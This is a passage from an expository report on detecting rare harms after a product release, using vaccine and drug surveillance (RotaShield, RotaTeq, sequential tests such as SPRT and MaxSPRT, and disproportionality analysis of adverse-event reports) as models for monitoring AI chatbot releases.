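A harm concentrated in one group like this is easy to miss in an average over all recipients. Myocarditis also has other causes, such as viral infections, so investigators have to compare its rate among vaccinated boys with the usual rate for boys of that age.

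### A trial large enough for one named harm

When Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, Merck was already testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now had to show that it did not cause intussusception at a similar rate. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Merck employees, explains how the company chose the size of the trial. New vaccines were usually given to 5,000 to 10,000 people before licensing, but Merck planned for at least 60,000 infants, half of them on a placebo. It expected about eight cases of intussusception by chance, four in each group, during the 102 days for which it would count them.

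The vaccine had to meet two conditions. An independent board reviewed every confirmed case as it occurred and could stop the trial if vaccinated infants had significantly more cases than infants given placebo. At the end, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be no higher than 10. With eight cases in total, the vaccine would pass if four were in each group but fail if five were among vaccinated infants.

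Merck simulated the trial to check these rules. A harmless vaccine passed in 94% of runs, and one with RotaShield's pattern of risk triggered an early stop in 85% to 91%, partly because the board monitored the first week after each dose separately.

The results were still inconclusive after 60,000 infants, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (Vesikari, Matson and colleagues, 2006) reported six cases of intussusception among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo within 42 days of a dose. Adjusted for the repeated checks, the relative risk was 1.6 (confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). Merck's vaccine, RotaTeq, passed, but the trial could not rule out a sixfold increase in risk. *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) reported that GlaxoSmithKline's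 trial of its own vaccine, Rotarix, in 63,225 infants also found no increase in intussusception.

Such trials are expensive and slow. Merck's trial took four years and used more than 500 sites in 11 countries. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and lost track of fewer than 0.1% of the infants. The United States had no rotavirus vaccine from October 1999 until it licensed RotaTeq in February 2006.

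Even trials of this size missed a smaller risk. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants*, an FDA-funded study done after licensing, estimated that RotaTeq caused about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses. At that rate, the expected number of extra cases in Merck's trial would have been about half a case. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* pooled 25 trials with 200,594 participants and found 11 cases among vaccinated infants and 9 among those on placebo within 31 days. Yih and colleagues note that an earlier US study of 309,844 first doses of RotaTeq had also found no significant increase.

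The CDC now estimates that rotavirus vaccines cause intussusception in 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 US infants, or 40 to 120 infants a year. The vaccines remain in use because their benefits are much larger. In Merck's trial, RotaTeq prevented about 95% of hospital admissions and emergency visits for the types of rotavirus it targets.

An AI company could copy Merck's approach for one harm it already knows about by defining a case, setting a limit and enrolling enough users. But Merck knew which harm to look for, and when it was likely to occur, only because half a million infants had received RotaShield.

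### What made detection possible

RotaShield's harm was easy to recognize because intussusception shows up on an X-ray and most of the affected infants fell ill within days of a dose. The Janssen clots were rarer but even more distinctive, so six cases were enough to justify a pause in vaccination.

Common illnesses that develop slowly are much harder to link to a medicine. The painkiller Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, which are common anyway, so a doctor had little reason to suspect the drug in any one case. Vioxx stayed on the US market until 2004, although some researchers argue that the risk was visible up to four years earlier, according to Davis. Among AI harms, Thai characters in an English answer resemble intussusception, because the problem is obvious. Depression that slowly worsens over months of conversation is more like the heart attacks in Vioxx patients, because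 it is hard to link to the model in any one case.

Investigators also needed a background rate and a count of doses. Fifteen cases would have meant little without New York's hospital records from before the vaccine and Wyeth's estimate of how many doses infants had received. AI companies can count conversations far more precisely than Wyeth could count doses, but they usually have no background rate for what happens to users afterward. Some chatbot users will have a psychotic episode in any given week whether or not the chatbot contributes, and a company needs to know roughly how many to tell whether it is seeing more than expected.

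Finally, doctors and families had somewhere to send reports, and someone read them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) cannot prove that a vaccine caused an illness, but it covers the whole country and gave the first warning about RotaShield. CDC then used hospital and insurance records to test whether the vaccine was the cause.

### Approval with conditions

Regulators can approve a product without first demanding proof of safety, on condition that its maker keeps studying it. The FDA did this with RotaShield when it required the Kaiser study. Similarly, according to the ICH guideline, Japan accepts data on as few as 500 people before approval because it requires surveillance afterward.

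In Europe, companies have to write a *risk management plan*. It describes the known and possible risks, what information is missing, and how the company will investigate both and reduce the risks. Regulators must approve the plan and can add risks or demand new studies. Duijnhoven and colleagues also discuss *adaptive licensing*, in which a medicine gets its first approval on less evidence but keeps it only if later studies go well.

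Required follow-up studies help only if companies complete them and the studies are large enough. A US review found that companies often made slow progress on these studies or never started them. The Kaiser study of RotaShield had covered only 9,802 vaccinated infants by June 1999, about as many as the trials before licensing, so it could support the suspicion that the vaccine caused harm but not confirm it.

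An AI company could do the equivalent by promoting a candidate model with a written list of the harms its tests could not rule out, a way to measure each one, and a rule for when to withdraw the model. The company would usually set these conditions for itself, whereas Wyeth had to satisfy the FDA.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

A model release is like a drug approval in that a small group tries the product first, a much larger group gets it afterward, and some harms appear only in the larger group. At ChatGPT's scale, a harm as common as RotaShield's, affecting 1 in 10,000 users in a week, would affect 120,000 people. There would be plenty of cases to count, but they would be hard to recognize.

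AI companies have some tools that vaccine investigators lack. They can log the exact exchange between user and model, whereas a medical record usually shows only that an infant received a dose. Engineers can replay the same conversation with both the old and new models, but no doctor could repeat a vaccination to see whether it caused an illness. Companies can also keep a random group of users on the old model for comparison, instead of relying on hospital records from earlier years.

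But chat logs show little of what happened to the user outside the conversation. Vaccine investigators, by contrast, can see hospital diagnoses but have to work out whether the vaccine caused them. To see both conversations and diagnoses, a company would need to link chats to medical records, which would be a serious intrusion on privacy.

Companies can also withdraw a model that runs on their own servers much faster than a manufacturer can recall a vaccine. OpenAI took about a day to return all its users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. Fast withdrawal makes it less risky to promote a model on incomplete evidence, provided that the company notices the harm and the old version is better. But developers cannot recall copies of a model that people have downloaded.

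AI models differ from vaccines most in how much the product and its use can vary. Every dose of RotaShield was meant to be identical, and infants received it on a fixed schedule for one purpose. Weidinger and colleagues point out that developers deliberately leave the uses of generative AI open, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that risks may develop over a long relationship with a user. A model's behavior can also change when the company edits its system prompt or gives it a new tool.

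RotaShield was in use for ten and a half months before CDC recommended a pause. OpenAI updated GPT-4o often enough that users would have gone through four more versions in that time. If a company pools harm reports from all versions, a fault in one is harder to detect, but by the time it has enough reports on a single version, it may have replaced that version. To count harms correctly, the company has to record which model, system prompt and tools produced each reply, much as a VAERS report has to identify the vaccine a child received.

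## Sequential tests that watch a release as data arrive

An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look at the data, at a time chosen in advance. A company that has just released a candidate model will want to know at once if harms are rising, so its staff will look at the counts every day or every week. *Sequential tests* let them do this without raising more false alarms than planned.

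### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose a candidate is exactly as safe as the old model, and the company tests for a difference at the usual 5% level. If the company checks the data once, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each further check raises the overall chance, because the company stops at the first significant result, even if later data would have made the difference non-significant.

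The chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites the resulting false-alarm rates from a 1969 paper by Armitage and colleagues. The rate is 14.2% after 5 equally spaced looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000. The rate after 5 looks is lower than the 23% for five tests on separate data because each look reuses the data from the earlier ones.

A stricter threshold can offset the false alarms added by repeated looks at the data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case in which ten looks raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. This works only if the analysts decide on the number of looks beforehand.

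Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix, where all three worked, kept repeating tests meant for a single use, hoping to catch faults early. They simulated 100 canary releases in which the two versions were identical, and tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the 100 releases, while the researchers' sequential test raised none.

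### Wald's test for counts

Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test*, or SPRT, in the 1940s. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) gives the version for counts of rare events. This version compares the hypothesis that the harm occurs at the old rate with the hypothesis that it occurs exactly r times as often.

Let μ be the number of harms expected so far at the old rate, and x the number observed. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of x harms is e^(−μ) μˣ / x! under the first claim and e^(−rμ) (rμ)ˣ / x! under the second. Dividing the second by the first and taking the logarithm gives the *log likelihood ratio*:

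LLR = x ln r − (r − 1)μ

Each harm raises the LLR by ln r, and it falls steadily as people use the model without harm.

The company chooses a false-alarm rate α and a chance β of missing a real increase. It raises an alarm if the LLR reaches ln((1 − β)/α), and concludes that there is no such increase if the LLR falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). It keeps collecting data while the LLR is between these boundaries.

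If the company raises an alarm only when the data are at least A times as probable with the increase as without it, the chance of an alarm with the increase is at least A times the chance of a false alarm. When the chance of an alarm with the increase is 1 − β, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most (1 − β)/A. Setting the upper boundary A to (1 − β)/α makes that limit equal to α. The same argument in reverse gives the lower boundary.

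In the running example, a group of one million users gets the candidate, and the old rate would produce one harm a week among them. To test for a doubling of that rate with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the company sets the boundaries at 2.77 and −1.56. Each harm adds 0.69 to the LLR, and each week subtracts 1. Here is an invented series of weekly counts.

| Week | New harms | Total harms | Expected at the old rate | LLR |
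|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 2.32 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 7 | 4.09 |

The alarm comes in week 7. On average, this test takes about six weeks if the candidate is harmless and a little over seven if it has doubled the rate, while a test with a single look needs at least ten. The SPRT's error rates are also slightly better than planned, because weekly counts tend to jump past a boundary instead of landing on it. But these times are averages, and if the rate has doubled, about one run in five will still be undecided after ten weeks.

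### When nobody knows the size of the increase

Wald's test requires the company to specify the size of increase it is looking for, and the result can depend on that choice. Suppose the candidate raises the rate of harm by 20%. A test for a doubling will typically end with a finding of no increase after about nine expected harms, because a 20% increase is closer to no change than to a doubling. A test for a 20% increase will typically detect the increase, but only after about 150 expected harms.

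US vaccine researchers ran into this problem when they tested a new childhood vaccine for both a 20% increase in risk and a doubling of risk. The two tests gave opposite results, as Davis recalls, so the vaccine's apparent safety depended on the size of the increase they tested for, which they had little basis for choosing.

One of their statisticians, Martin Kulldorff, solved the problem with the *maximized* SPRT, or MaxSPRT. It tests the claim that the relative risk is 1 against the claim that it is anything above 1. At each look, it uses whichever increase fits the data best, which is simply x/μ. The LLR becomes

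LLR = x ln(x/μ) − (x − μ)

if x is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise.

Always choosing the best-fitting increase makes the LLR larger, so Wald's boundaries no longer apply. Analysts compute a *critical value* instead. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this by simulation. A computer generates perhaps a million series of counts for a harmless product and records the highest LLR each series reaches at any of the planned looks. The critical value is the LLR that only 5% of the series exceed.

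More looks give a harmless product more chances to reach a high LLR, so analysts have to plan the length of surveillance in advance. The test has no lower boundary, so it ends only when it raises an alarm or the planned period is over.

For ten weekly looks in the running example, the critical value is about 2.55. In the invented series, the maximized LLR reaches 2.67 in week 5, so MaxSPRT would raise the alarm two weeks before Wald's test. Wald's boundary is cautious and holds for any number of weeks, while MaxSPRT's critical value is exact for ten.

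The formula treats the old rate as exactly known. If the rate was estimated from little past data, a version called conditional MaxSPRT accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate. Another version, for two groups followed at the same time, tests whether too large a share of the harms falls in one of them. It would suit an A/B test or a holdback group.

### Weekly vaccine surveillance in the United States

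The researchers in Davis's account worked on the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC set up with four health plans in 1990. It later grew to ten plans with more than nine million members. Its records link each person's vaccinations to later diagnoses, so researchers know how many people got a vaccine and did not fall ill, which they cannot learn from VAERS reports.

After RotaShield and Vioxx, federal agencies wanted to detect harms closer to real time. The Datalink responded with *rapid cycle analysis*, which became part of its regular work in 2005. Each week, every health plan sends a small table of how many people were vaccinated and how many of them had certain diagnoses, by age and sex. Researchers choose the diagnoses beforehand, based on trial results, VAERS reports and published concerns, and apply a sequential test to the totals.

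Researchers first tried the method on old records, feeding in the data as if it were arriving week by week. Suling and Pigeot report that the test detected RotaShield's link to intussusception after 2,589 doses. The early detection must have involved some luck, though, because that many doses would have caused fewer than one extra case on average.

The same trial run also produced a misleading result. When the researchers compared an older whooping-cough vaccine with the newer one that replaced it, the older vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures, although earlier trials had shown the opposite. The health plans had been getting better at collecting data, so they recorded more seizures later on, when the newer vaccine was in use. After the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer, as expected.

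A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it improved its harm classifier and then compared this month's harm count with last month's. The better classifier would find more harms regardless of which model was running.

In regular use, the system found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox nearly doubled the risk of seizures compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98; 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Most were fever seizures, and they peaked seven to ten days after vaccination. Further analyses confirmed the result, and CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children unless a parent preferred the combined vaccine.

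### COVID-19 vaccines in Korea

South Korea had no such system when it began vaccinating against COVID-19 in February 2021. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs what such a system would have found. The researchers linked the national vaccination register to insurance claims for more than 43 million people and ran MaxSPRT on the data that had arrived by the end of each month. They tested for myocarditis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and heart attacks. To check the method, they also tested for an inflammation of the colon that vaccines are not thought to cause.

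The clearest gain was for myocarditis. Among people aged 18 to 39 who had received a first dose of an mRNA vaccine, the test signaled on September 30, 2021, with 11 cases where about 1.6 were expected. Korea's disease control agency did not announce that the vaccines caused myocarditis until March 14, 2022, five and a half months later. For a protein-based vaccine, the signal came in June 2022 and the agency's announcement in December. The test also signaled for anaphylaxis in April 2021, but the agency had accepted that link from the start. It did not signal for heart attacks or the colon condition.

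Other countries had already reported myocarditis by the time the Korean test would have signaled. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that these reports may have led Korean doctors to diagnose myocarditis more readily, which would have strengthened the signal. Their test controlled false alarms within each combination of age group, vaccine type and dose, but not across all of them. When they adjusted for seasonal changes, two of the anaphylaxis signals disappeared.

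The study also gives an extreme example of the winner's curse, the tendency of a first alarm to exaggerate the harm. Among people aged 18 to 39 who had received a first dose of a viral-vector vaccine, the first alarm for anaphylaxis came after nine cases, when 0.01 were expected, a relative risk of 900. By the end of the study, there were 43 cases and the estimated relative risk was 41. Each signal for the protein-based vaccine was based on two cases.

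### Tests that are valid at any time

Software engineers often don't know in advance how long they will watch a release. *Anytime-valid* tests keep their stated false-alarm rate even when no end is planned. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) develops one for comparing counts of events such as errors.

Suppose half of all users have the new version of a program and the rest have the old one. If the two versions are equally good, the next error is equally likely to come from either. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds on which version will produce each error then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, whatever the strategy and however long the game lasts. Raising an alarm when the gambler reaches $20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks the results.

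In the simplest version of Lindon and Malek's test, after a errors from the new version and b from the old, with n = a + b, the gambler has

2ⁿ × a! × b! / (n + 1)!

dollars. If the first eight errors all come from the new version, this is about 28, which is enough for an alarm. If errors come from the new version twice as often as from the old, the total will typically pass 20 after about 90 errors. The test with a single look in the earlier calculations needed about 71 harms in total to detect a doubling, and the difference is part of the price of unlimited looks. Because the test uses only the share of errors from each version, a busy evening that raises both error rates together does not distort it.

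The same calculation gives a *confidence sequence*, a range for the true ratio that the analyst updates after every event. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true ratio at all looks together, while an ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing it at one planned look.

For its canary releases, Netflix used a related test that compares whole distributions instead of averages. In one release, the new version took longer to start a film after the viewer pressed play, and the test detected the delay after about 65 seconds. The median delay had grown by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and starts that were already slow had become even slower. In another release, a bug kept films from starting on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier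 method would have taken at least 30 minutes in each case.

Lindon and Malek describe a bug at a large streaming company that affected about 60% of devices. Their test caught it in less than a second. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) applies a similar test to customer-support calls. A rewrite meant to speed up playback had made it crash, and the test detected the rise in calls almost immediately.

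All of these faults were frequent, and the events that revealed them arrived in large numbers. Lindon and colleagues note that even at Netflix, their test takes longer for rarely used devices. If the company in the running example gives each model to a million users, a candidate that doubles the harm will produce two harms a week and the old model one. The 90 harms that the anytime-valid test typically needs would take 30 weeks. Checking the data every second instead of every week would barely help, because there would be nothing new to see between harms.

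### What the absence of an alarm means

A sequential test can end in the candidate's favor on very little data. If only two harms occur in the first three weeks of the running example, Wald's test stops with the conclusion that the rate has not doubled. But two harms in 3 million user-weeks give a 95% upper bound of 2.1 per million, which does not rule out a doubling at that level of confidence. The company accepted this when it allowed a 20% chance of missing a doubling.

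MaxSPRT can provide even less reassurance. Under the ten-week plan, a candidate could cause 17 harms where ten were expected without setting off the alarm, if the earlier counts also stayed below the threshold. Treated as a single count, 17 harms in 10 million user-weeks are compatible with a rate of up to 2.5 per million. If the company reported only that "surveillance raised no alarm", readers would not know that the best estimate was a 70% increase in harms.

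The Vaccine Safety Datalink faced a similar situation with Menactra, a meningitis vaccine licensed in 2005. Soon after the vaccine was introduced, VAERS received a few reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. Rapid cycle analysis had been running from the start and showed no increase in the syndrome. Davis writes that this was reassuring enough for vaccination to continue, but that a definitive answer would take a considerably larger study. The result made a large increase less likely but did not establish that the vaccine was safe.

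A company can use sequential methods to certify a model, but it needs a different stopping rule. It must keep collecting data until the upper end of a confidence sequence for the harm rate falls below the company's limit. Lindon and colleagues use a similar rule to end canary tests in which nothing seems wrong. Developers choose the largest difference they consider unimportant, and the test stops once the data rule out any larger difference. However, if the limit is one harm in a million user-weeks, the company still needs at least the 3 million harm-free user-weeks that the rule of three requires, and usually many more.

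### Bias that more data cannot remove

Sequential tests limit false alarms due to chance, but if the comparison is unfair, as it was with the whooping-cough vaccines, more data will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems for near real-time vaccine surveillance and found that only 75% of studies dealt with *confounding*, in which another difference between the groups produces the apparent effect.

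Schuemie and colleagues measured how much this matters with *negative controls*, outcomes that the product cannot plausibly cause. Using health records from the 2009–2010 swine-flu vaccination campaign, they tested 93 such outcomes, including bruised toes and hepatitis C, every month for nine months. Any signal was a false alarm, so a sound method should have signaled for about 5% of them.

| Correction | Compared with rates from the previous year | Compared with the same people at other times |
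|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the previous year's rates as the benchmark, correcting for repeated looks still left more than three times the intended number of false alarms. *Empirical calibration* removed more of them. Analysts first estimate the effect of the vaccine on each negative control. The true effects are all zero, so whatever pattern remains after allowing for chance must come from bias. They describe this bias by its average μ and its spread σ, both on a logarithmic scale. When they test a real outcome, they ask whether the estimated effect b is larger than bias and chance together would explain:

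z = (b − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

Here s is the ordinary standard error. Suppose an analysis finds a 60% increase, so that b is 0.47, and s is 0.2. Without calibration, z is 2.35 and the result looks convincing, since chance alone would produce an increase this large less than 1% of the time. If the negative controls show an average increase of 20% and a spread of 0.2, z falls to about 1.0, and bias and chance together would produce an increase this large about 15% of the time.

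Calibration assumes that the bias in the outcome of interest resembles the bias in the negative controls. Schuemie and colleagues call this a leap of faith, but a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* found that comparisons with past rates wrongly flagged 20% to 100% of negative controls. In that study, calibration lowered the false-alarm rate to its intended level but caused the tests to miss more real harms.

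In the swine-flu data, calibration was almost unnecessary when researchers compared people's health in the 28 days after vaccination with the same people's health at other times, because that comparison had little bias to remove. An AI company can reduce bias further with a randomized holdback group, although randomization doesn't correct a classifier that reacts to the candidate model's writing style.

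A company that has to compare periods before and after promotion could use its own negative controls. For example, it could track the share of new users who mention self-harm in their first message, which they write before the model has replied. If that share rises after promotion, the cause is a change in who is using the chatbot or what is happening in their lives, not the candidate's replies.

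### When past counts change

Sequential tests also assume that earlier counts won't change. Counts from medical records often do, because doctors revise diagnoses and insurers audit claims. An AI company would have the same problem whenever its reviewers overturned a classifier's flag that the test had already counted.

*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) shows how much damage one correction can do. *Alpha spending* means dividing the total false-alarm allowance (alpha) among the planned looks. In the paper's example, analysts allow 2.5% for each of two looks. They compare a risk period just after vaccination with a control period twice as long, so if the vaccine is harmless, each case has a one-in-three chance of falling in the risk period. The first look has four cases, and they raise an alarm only if all four fall in the risk period, which would happen by chance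 1.2% of the time.

Suppose all four cases fall in the risk period, and the analysts raise the alarm. They then learn that one case belonged in the control period. Chance would put at least three of four cases in the risk period 11% of the time, more than twice the false-alarm allowance for the entire study. Analysts usually handle such changes by freezing the data, even if it later proves wrong, or by starting again as if they had used none of their allowance. Silva and Maro consider neither approach satisfactory.

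They propose deciding in advance how many counting errors the test should tolerate and raising the alarm threshold to match. In simulations of Poisson counts with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, two false cases raised the actual rate to 11.9% when the threshold allowed for no errors, but only to 5.2% when it allowed for two. The higher threshold delays real alarms by roughly two or three events for each error it allows for. In the running example, with a million users on a candidate that has doubled the harm, that delay is a week or more. A company could avoid many of the revisions by counting only flags that reviewers have confirmed, but its counts would then arrive later.

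## Spontaneous reports and disproportionality analysis

Sequential tests can detect only harms that someone has already decided to count. People usually discover unexpected harms through *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, patients and manufacturers submit when they suspect a product has hurt someone. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, describe these reports as still the main source of warnings about medicines already on the market.

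### How a report reaches a database

If a patient develops a blistering rash a week after starting a new drug, the patient or a doctor can report it directly to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which passes the report on. According to Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, manufacturers send a report faster if the harm was serious and is not listed on the drug's label. In Europe, manufacturers have 15 days to submit a serious case and 90 days to submit any other.

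Who writes the reports varies by country. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) found that consumers write 53% of the reports in the FDA's drug database, physicians 25%, and lawyers 2.5%. In Japan, physicians write 70% of the reports.

A report describes the patient, the suspected products and what happened, partly in fixed fields and partly in free text. So that reports can be counted, staff translate each description into a term from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary, and each brand name into an active substance. Two people can code the same illness differently, which splits its cases between two counts. Agencies exchange the coded reports in a common international format.

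Agencies often receive the same case more than once. A doctor and a manufacturer may both report it, and if the doctor also publishes it in a journal, several companies may find the article and report it again. Agencies therefore compare incoming reports with those they already hold. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) reports that staff assessed 202,820 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025.

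| Database | Who runs it | Reports at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the World Health Organization | 42.4 million |
| EudraVigilance | European Medicines Agency | 31.3 million, on 17.9 million cases |
| FAERS (drugs) | FDA | 26.3 million |
| VAERS (vaccines) | FDA and CDC | 2.7 million |

EudraVigilance received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, and the FDA's database, FAERS, received more than 2 million. The databases overlap heavily. VigiBase, which collects reports from more than 160 countries, also contains over half of the FDA's drug reports.

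In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS and the agency's other databases and also displays VAERS data. The old databases together received about 6 million reports a year, including some on medical devices, cosmetics and animal drugs. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* notes that the FDA has not made clear how it will check the credibility of reports it publishes so quickly.

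### Why reports give no rate

A reporting database contains neither the number of people a drug harmed nor the number who took it, so an analyst cannot use the database alone to calculate how often the drug causes a harm.

Most harms go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the harms doctors detected with those they reported. According to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, the median estimate was that 94% of harms went unreported, and half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

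*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites very different reporting rates, even for severe skin reactions. Canada's monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel off. At one Australian center, doctors had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. Analysts could correct for underreporting if the rate were constant, but at these two rates, 30 reports could represent about 42 cases or 750.

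The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, because those who had no trouble with it have no reason to file one. The FDA warns that AEMS reports cannot be used to estimate rates of occurrence. An AI company would at least know how many people had used each model, but not what share of the harms users had reported.

### The two-by-two table

*Disproportionality analysis* gets around both gaps by checking whether an event makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports compared with reports on other drugs. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on one drug, 30 of which mention a certain event, and 10,000 reports on all other drugs, 100 of which mention it.

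| | Name the event | Do not name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3% / 1% = 3.0

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (30 / 970) / (100 / 9,900) = 3.06

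Its 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

The square root is 0.211, which gives an interval from about 2.0 to 4.6. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the high ratio.

Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, define the PRR the other way around, as the drug's share of reports that list the event divided by its share of reports that don't. With that definition, the PRR for the same table is 2.6. The odds ratio is 3.06 either way.

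The missing numbers can cancel out of the odds ratio. If twice as many people took the drug, both 30 and 970 would double and the odds ratio would stay the same. If doctors reported one in 10 of this drug's harms but only one in 50 of the harms from older drugs, each row would shrink by its own factor and the odds ratio would still not change. The odds ratio does change if doctors report this particular event more readily for this drug.

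The PRR also changes if the drug's other harms change. Suppose the manufacturer fixes a fault in the tablet that had caused nausea, which prevents 700 of the 970 other reports. The same 30 reports now make up 10% of the drug's total, and the PRR rises from 3 to 10, although the drug has become safer and the event is as rare as before. Conversely, thousands of headache reports for a drug can lower the PRR for a more serious event enough that it goes unnoticed.

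Analysts usually set a threshold for calling a result a signal. Panajotovikj and Mestres used a common kind of rule, which requires at least five reports and a PRR whose 95% interval lies entirely above 1. In FAERS, 1.6 million combinations of a drug and an event met this threshold, or 21% of all reported combinations. Only about 2.5% would meet it by chance. Most of these signals therefore reflect some real pattern in the reports, but it is implausible that they represent 1.6 million separate side effects.

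### Small counts and shrinkage

Ratios become unstable when the counts are small. If the drug in the example had only 100 reports, three of which named the event, its odds ratio would still be 3.06, but the interval would run from 0.95 to 9.8.

The problem is worse for rare drugs and rare events. Analysts calculate an *expected count* for each combination by multiplying the drug's total reports by the event's total and dividing by all the reports in the database. Dame, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Ontology–Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions*, compare one report against an expected count of 0.001 with 100 reports against an expected count of 0.1. The ratio is 1,000 in both cases, but a single report could easily be a coincidence or a typing error. Among a million combinations with an expected count of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 1,000 with at least one report,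 and sorting by ratio would put these at the top of the list.

*Shrinkage* methods pull ratios toward 1, and pull hardest when there is little data. The simplest uses the *information component* (IC), which compares the observed count n with the expected count E on a logarithmic scale after adding half a report to each:

IC = log₂[(n + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means there are as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. In the worked table, 130 of the 11,000 reports include the event, so the expected count for the drug is 1,000 × 130 / 11,000, or 11.8. The IC is log₂(30.5 / 12.3), or about 1.3, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.5. That ratio is lower than the PRR of 3.0 mainly because the expected count includes the drug's own 30 reports.

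The *gamma-Poisson shrinker* learns from the database how far to pull. It assumes that the count for each combination follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE, where λ is the true ratio. The values of λ across all combinations follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, and the computer chooses the mixture's five parameters to fit the whole database. With a single gamma distribution of shape α and rate β, the estimate of λ would be

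(α + n) / (β + E)

as if the analyst had already seen α reports where β were expected. With two distributions, the estimate is a weighted average, and the weights depend on which distribution explains the count better. The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) averages λ on a logarithmic scale and converts the result back to a ratio.

The next table applies both methods. Its EBGM values use the parameters that, according to Dame and colleagues, are the usual starting point for fitting. An analyst who fitted the parameters to a real database would get somewhat different values.

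| Reports | Expected | Plain ratio | IC | IC as a ratio | EBGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 7.4 | 168 | about 500 |
| 30 | 11.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Shrinkage cuts the single report's ratio from 1,000 to about 3 and barely changes the ratio in the worked example. Analysts then usually call a result a signal if the lower end of the 95% range for the IC is above 0. That lower end is about 0.7 for the worked example and −2.2 for the single report.

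This caution can delay detection of a real new harm, which also begins as a small count. The lower end of the IC cannot rise above 0 until the third report arrives, however low the expected count is. For a distinctive illness that almost never occurs by itself, a doctor who reads the first two reports may reasonably be alarmed before then.

Tan and colleagues object to reducing these results to a yes or no. Two drug-event combinations may both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, with a range of 1.05 to 4.95 for one and 1.45 to 1.65 for the other. Both count as signals, but the first could reflect almost no excess or a nearly fivefold one.

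### Publicity, masking and the reason for treatment

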